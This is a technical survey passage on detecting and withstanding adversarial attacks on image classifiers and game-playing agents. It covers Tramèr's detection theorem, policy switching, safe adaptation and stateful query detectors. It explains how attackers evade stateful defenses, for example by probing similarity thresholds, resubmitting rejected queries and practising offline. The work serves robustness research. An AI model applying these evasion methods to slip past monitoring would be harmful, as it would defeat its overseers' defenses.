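Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that recognising an attack on an image classifier is closer in difficulty to withstanding it than it seems. Detectors are appealing partly because recognising an attack sounds easier. In Tramèr's setting, the attacker makes a small change to an image $x$, whose correct label is $y$, so that the classifier mislabels it. The size of the change, measured by a distance $d$, can be at most $\varepsilon$.

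A detector in this setting is a classifier with one extra output, $\bot$, for "rejected". It is robust on $x$ if it labels the original image correctly and gives every altered image $\hat{x}$ within distance $\varepsilon$ either the correct label or a rejection. Its robust risk is the share of images on which this fails:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{det}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) \ne y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\big]\right].$$

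Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that never rejects. Given an altered image $\hat{x}$, the classifier runs the detector and uses its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that image. The new classifier's robust risk is no higher than the detector's, but only for attacks up to $\varepsilon/2$.

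The proof is short. Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ and the attacker has moved the image by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search must find something, because the original image is within reach and the detector accepts it. Any image $x'$ that it finds satisfies

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon.$$

The detector is robust up to $\varepsilon$, so an accepted image at that distance must have the correct label. For the same reason, a code that can detect a given number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

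The search is usually far too slow to use because it means solving a hard optimisation problem for each rejected image. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not computation, currently limits robust classifiers. Researchers can therefore use the theorem to check published claims. One detector supposedly achieved 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9 on a standard set of small photographs. This implies that a classifier could achieve 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier achieved 30% at that distance. Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a similar breakthrough that their designers had never mentioned. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

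A converse theorem shows how to turn a classifier robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ into a slow detector robust up to $\varepsilon$. Mathematically certified results fit this pattern well. A certified classifier reached 39% at one distance, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice that distance.

### What carries over to games

The argument applies almost unchanged to a single decision if the attacker tampers with the victim's sensors, because there is then a true observation and the victim should choose the move that suits it. Xiong and colleagues' denoiser, which replaces a flagged observation with an estimate of the true one, resembles a fast version of Tramèr's search.

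An attacker who makes only legal moves doesn't corrupt the victim's observations, so there is no true observation to recover. The blocker really is on the ground, and the best reply to a standing blocker may be wrong against one on the ground. The proof also needs a limit on the attacker, measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but the rules of a game impose no such limit. A defender could assume a limit, for example on the total variation distance between the opponent's policy and a normal policy in the state where they differ most. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, unlike the KL divergence used in most results on detection delay. Even with a suitable distance, the victim has seen only the opponent's moves so far, so it doesn't know which policy to search around.

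The other obstacle is that an agent in a game can't simply reject an input. Tramèr counts rejection as a success because a classifier can refuse to answer and stop there. A runner that detects an adversary must still reach the finish line, so even perfect detection doesn't help if the fallback is useless. In this respect, games are harder for detectors than images are.

In another respect the reduction becomes simpler, because the main policy, detector and fallback together form a single policy with memory. If this combination wins at least half its games against every possible attacker, it is already a policy with that guarantee, and obtaining it requires no search and no halving of distances. Tramèr's check on published claims therefore still works. A runner that held every blocker to 47% would be far more robust than either retrained runner, and a claim to have built one with a detector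 should receive the same scrutiny as a claim to have built one by retraining.

Detection with fallback might still be an easier way to build a robust player than retraining, because a detector only needs to recognise an attack. But good results against fixed attackers are not evidence that it is easier, since retraining achieves them too.

### Choosing among several trained policies

*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) combines training with switching. Its method, PROTECTED, trains a small set of policies in advance and learns during use which one works best. It judges each policy by the reward it earns, so it has no detector. The attacker alters what a simulated robot observes, within a fixed limit, and doesn't play as an opponent.

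The set should contain no redundant policies. A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Training therefore looks for the policy that adds most to the existing set $\{\pi^1, \dots, \pi^k\}$:

$$\pi^{k+1} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\omega} \max_{\nu} \Big( J(\pi, \nu) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \omega}\big[J(\pi', \nu)\big] \Big).$$

Here $J(\pi, \nu)$ is the reward of policy $\pi$ against attacker $\nu$, and $\omega$ is a mixture of the existing policies. In practice the researchers optimise a simpler lower bound on this quantity.

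In use, the robot picks one policy at random for each episode by a rule called EXP3. Policies that have earned more get exponentially larger weights. When a policy is picked, the rule divides its reward by the probability of picking it, so that policies it rarely tries aren't underrated. If each episode has $H$ steps worth at most 1 each, the average regret over $T$ episodes with $K$ policies is at most

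$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K \log K}{T}} + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the most that any policy outside the set could add. With five policies and 2,000 episodes, the first term is about 13% of the maximum reward. Reducing it to 1% would take over 300,000 episodes, although in the experiments the rule found the best policy within 800.

The same rule could choose between the original runner and the mask in You Shall Not Pass. Over 1,000 games the bound is about seven percentage points, so the runner could expect to win at least 36% of games against any sequence of the two known blockers. A feint at the start of a game wouldn't trigger a switch, because the rule depends only on game results. But the rule changes policy between games, so it offers little protection to a victim that plays a single match.

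Liu and colleagues tested sets of five policies on four simulated robots. For each kind of victim, they trained 108 attackers with different settings and reported the strongest. They also describe how an attacker should train if it knows the whole set and expects the victim to settle on the best policy in it. Under the strongest attack, their four-legged robot scored 4,312, compared with 3,164 for the best earlier method, and it also scored slightly more without an attack. Their two-legged walker scored 5,803, compared with 2,722. An appendix gives 4,239 for the walker, but that figure is identical to another method's best run, so it is probably a copying error. For the other two robots, the gains were small compared with the variation between episodes.

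The improvement came mostly from better training of the individual policies, and switching between them contributed little. When EXP3 chose among three policies from earlier methods, the four-legged robot scored only 3,246.

They also tested attackers that switched on and off, on a timetable or at random. PROTECTED earned more on average than the earlier methods in every case. But these attackers didn't respond to the victim's choices. An attacker that tracked the weights could strike whenever the weights favoured a policy suited to little or no attack. The regret bound covers such attacks only in a limited sense. It compares the victim with the best single policy against the attacks that occurred, but those attacks might have been different if the victim had chosen differently.

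The size of the set is a more basic problem. Liu and colleagues prove that in some tasks with $H$ steps, any set with fewer than $2^H$ policies falls at least 1/4 short of the best possible reward against some attacker. With ten steps, such a task would need at least 1,024 policies to avoid this shortfall. Three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods in their experiments, but choosing among policies can't help if an unfamiliar attack defeats every one in the set. Training the set also took about twice as long as training with the earlier methods.

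### Adapting without overfitting to one opponent

A victim can also adapt its policy to the opponent in front of it. Doing so usually makes the victim easier for other opponents to exploit. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, try to limit this by training the victim against a deliberately cautious model of its opponent. The model $\hat{\pi}$ minimises a sum of three losses:

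$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\big[\, L_{\text{normal}}(\pi) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{data}}(\pi) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{win}}(\pi) \,\big].$$

$L_{\text{normal}}$ grows as the model departs from a group of normally trained opponents. This regularisation term stops a few games from changing the model too much, and acts as a prior belief that the opponent is close to equilibrium play. $L_{\text{data}}$ grows as the model predicts the real opponent's observed moves less well, and $L_{\text{win}}$ grows as the model plays less effectively against the victim.

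In the test games, two players control different joints of one simulated body, either a swimmer or a four-legged robot. One player tries to move it forwards and the other backwards. The victim consists of five policies and adapts after ten episodes against an attacker trained to exploit it. While it adapts, a second attacker keeps training against it. The experiment is unusually relevant here because it tests a real adaptive attacker in a competitive game.

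Shen and How score victims on adaptation and robustness. An adaptation score of 1 means the victim does as well against the first attacker as one trained directly against that attacker. A robustness score of 1 means the victim resists the second attacker as well as one trained only against the group of ordinary opponents. Each of these two reference victims scores 0 on the other measure.

| Victim | Swimmer: adaptation, robustness | Four-legged robot: adaptation, robustness |
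|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.50, 1.01 | 0.60, 0.79 |
| Without regularisation | 0.67, −0.92 | 0.76, −0.60 |

Regularisation slightly reduced the victim's adaptation but greatly increased its robustness. Without regularisation, the victim was even easier to exploit than one trained directly against the first attacker.

The scores are relative, so they don't show how much the second attacker could still win. Shen and How also chose the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ by looking at results against both attackers, which biases the results in the method's favour. Neither attacker tried to mislead the model. During the ten episodes, the first had a fixed policy and the second had no influence on what the victim observed. An attacker that knew about the model could play one way while the victim was watching and another way afterwards, much as a false-alarm attacker does. The regularisation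 should limit the damage, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

### Watching for practice games

Most attackers in these experiments practised against the victim for a very long time. Games against adversarial goalkeepers in Kick and Defend average about 300 steps, so 20 million steps of practice would be more than 65,000 games. A defender who hosts the victim on its own servers could look for this practice instead of judging each game separately. Tseng and colleagues suggest this kind of defense for Go but didn't test it.

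The idea comes from image classification. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) noticed that attackers send long series of nearly identical images. Their system stores each account's recent queries and uses a neural network to convert every image into a short list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. If the average distance from a new query to its nearest stored neighbours falls below a threshold, the system flags the query and can close the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images, and measured security by the number of accounts an attacker would use up.

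In tests, the defense also held against an attacker that knew about it and disguised its queries, for instance by rotating each image slightly. *Blacklight* (2020) later reported that the defense catches only a small proportion of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts can get through. Blacklight's own defense compares queries across all accounts and rejects similar ones. Its designers reported that no attack succeeded against it, even with disguised queries.

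Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, then broke Blacklight and three similar defenses. Their attacker first sends trial queries to learn how different two images must be for the system to accept both, and adjusts the size of its changes accordingly. During the attack, it replaces any rejected query with a new one. With the defenses running, the best attacks' success rates rose from near zero to almost 100% on several sets of images.

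*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) examines the history of queries as a whole, on the grounds that comparing them in pairs is unstable and easy to evade. False alarms remain a problem. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which are harmless but almost identical.

Like a defense for an image classifier, a Go server that looks for repeated play could mistake honest users for attackers, since players often repeat an opening they are studying. It would also reveal when it had detected an attack, because the attacker could see an account close or the victim's style change. Detection is in some ways easier for the server than for an image classifier, because attackers in games need an enormous amount of practice, and the one that beat KataGo's December 2023 network built almost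 the same shape every time. The defender could also retrain the victim against the suspicious games, which takes little compute once it has found an attack.

However, this kind of detection works only if the attacker has to practise on the defender's server. Anyone can download KataGo and train against it in private. An attacker without a copy of the victim can train against a substitute, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their system can't detect an attack prepared entirely offline. Such attacks sometimes transfer between victims in games, as the tripping blockers showed, and people can use the cyclic attack on KataGo by hand. An attacker who prepares offline may therefore finish practising before its first game on the server, leaving no practice for the defender to detect.
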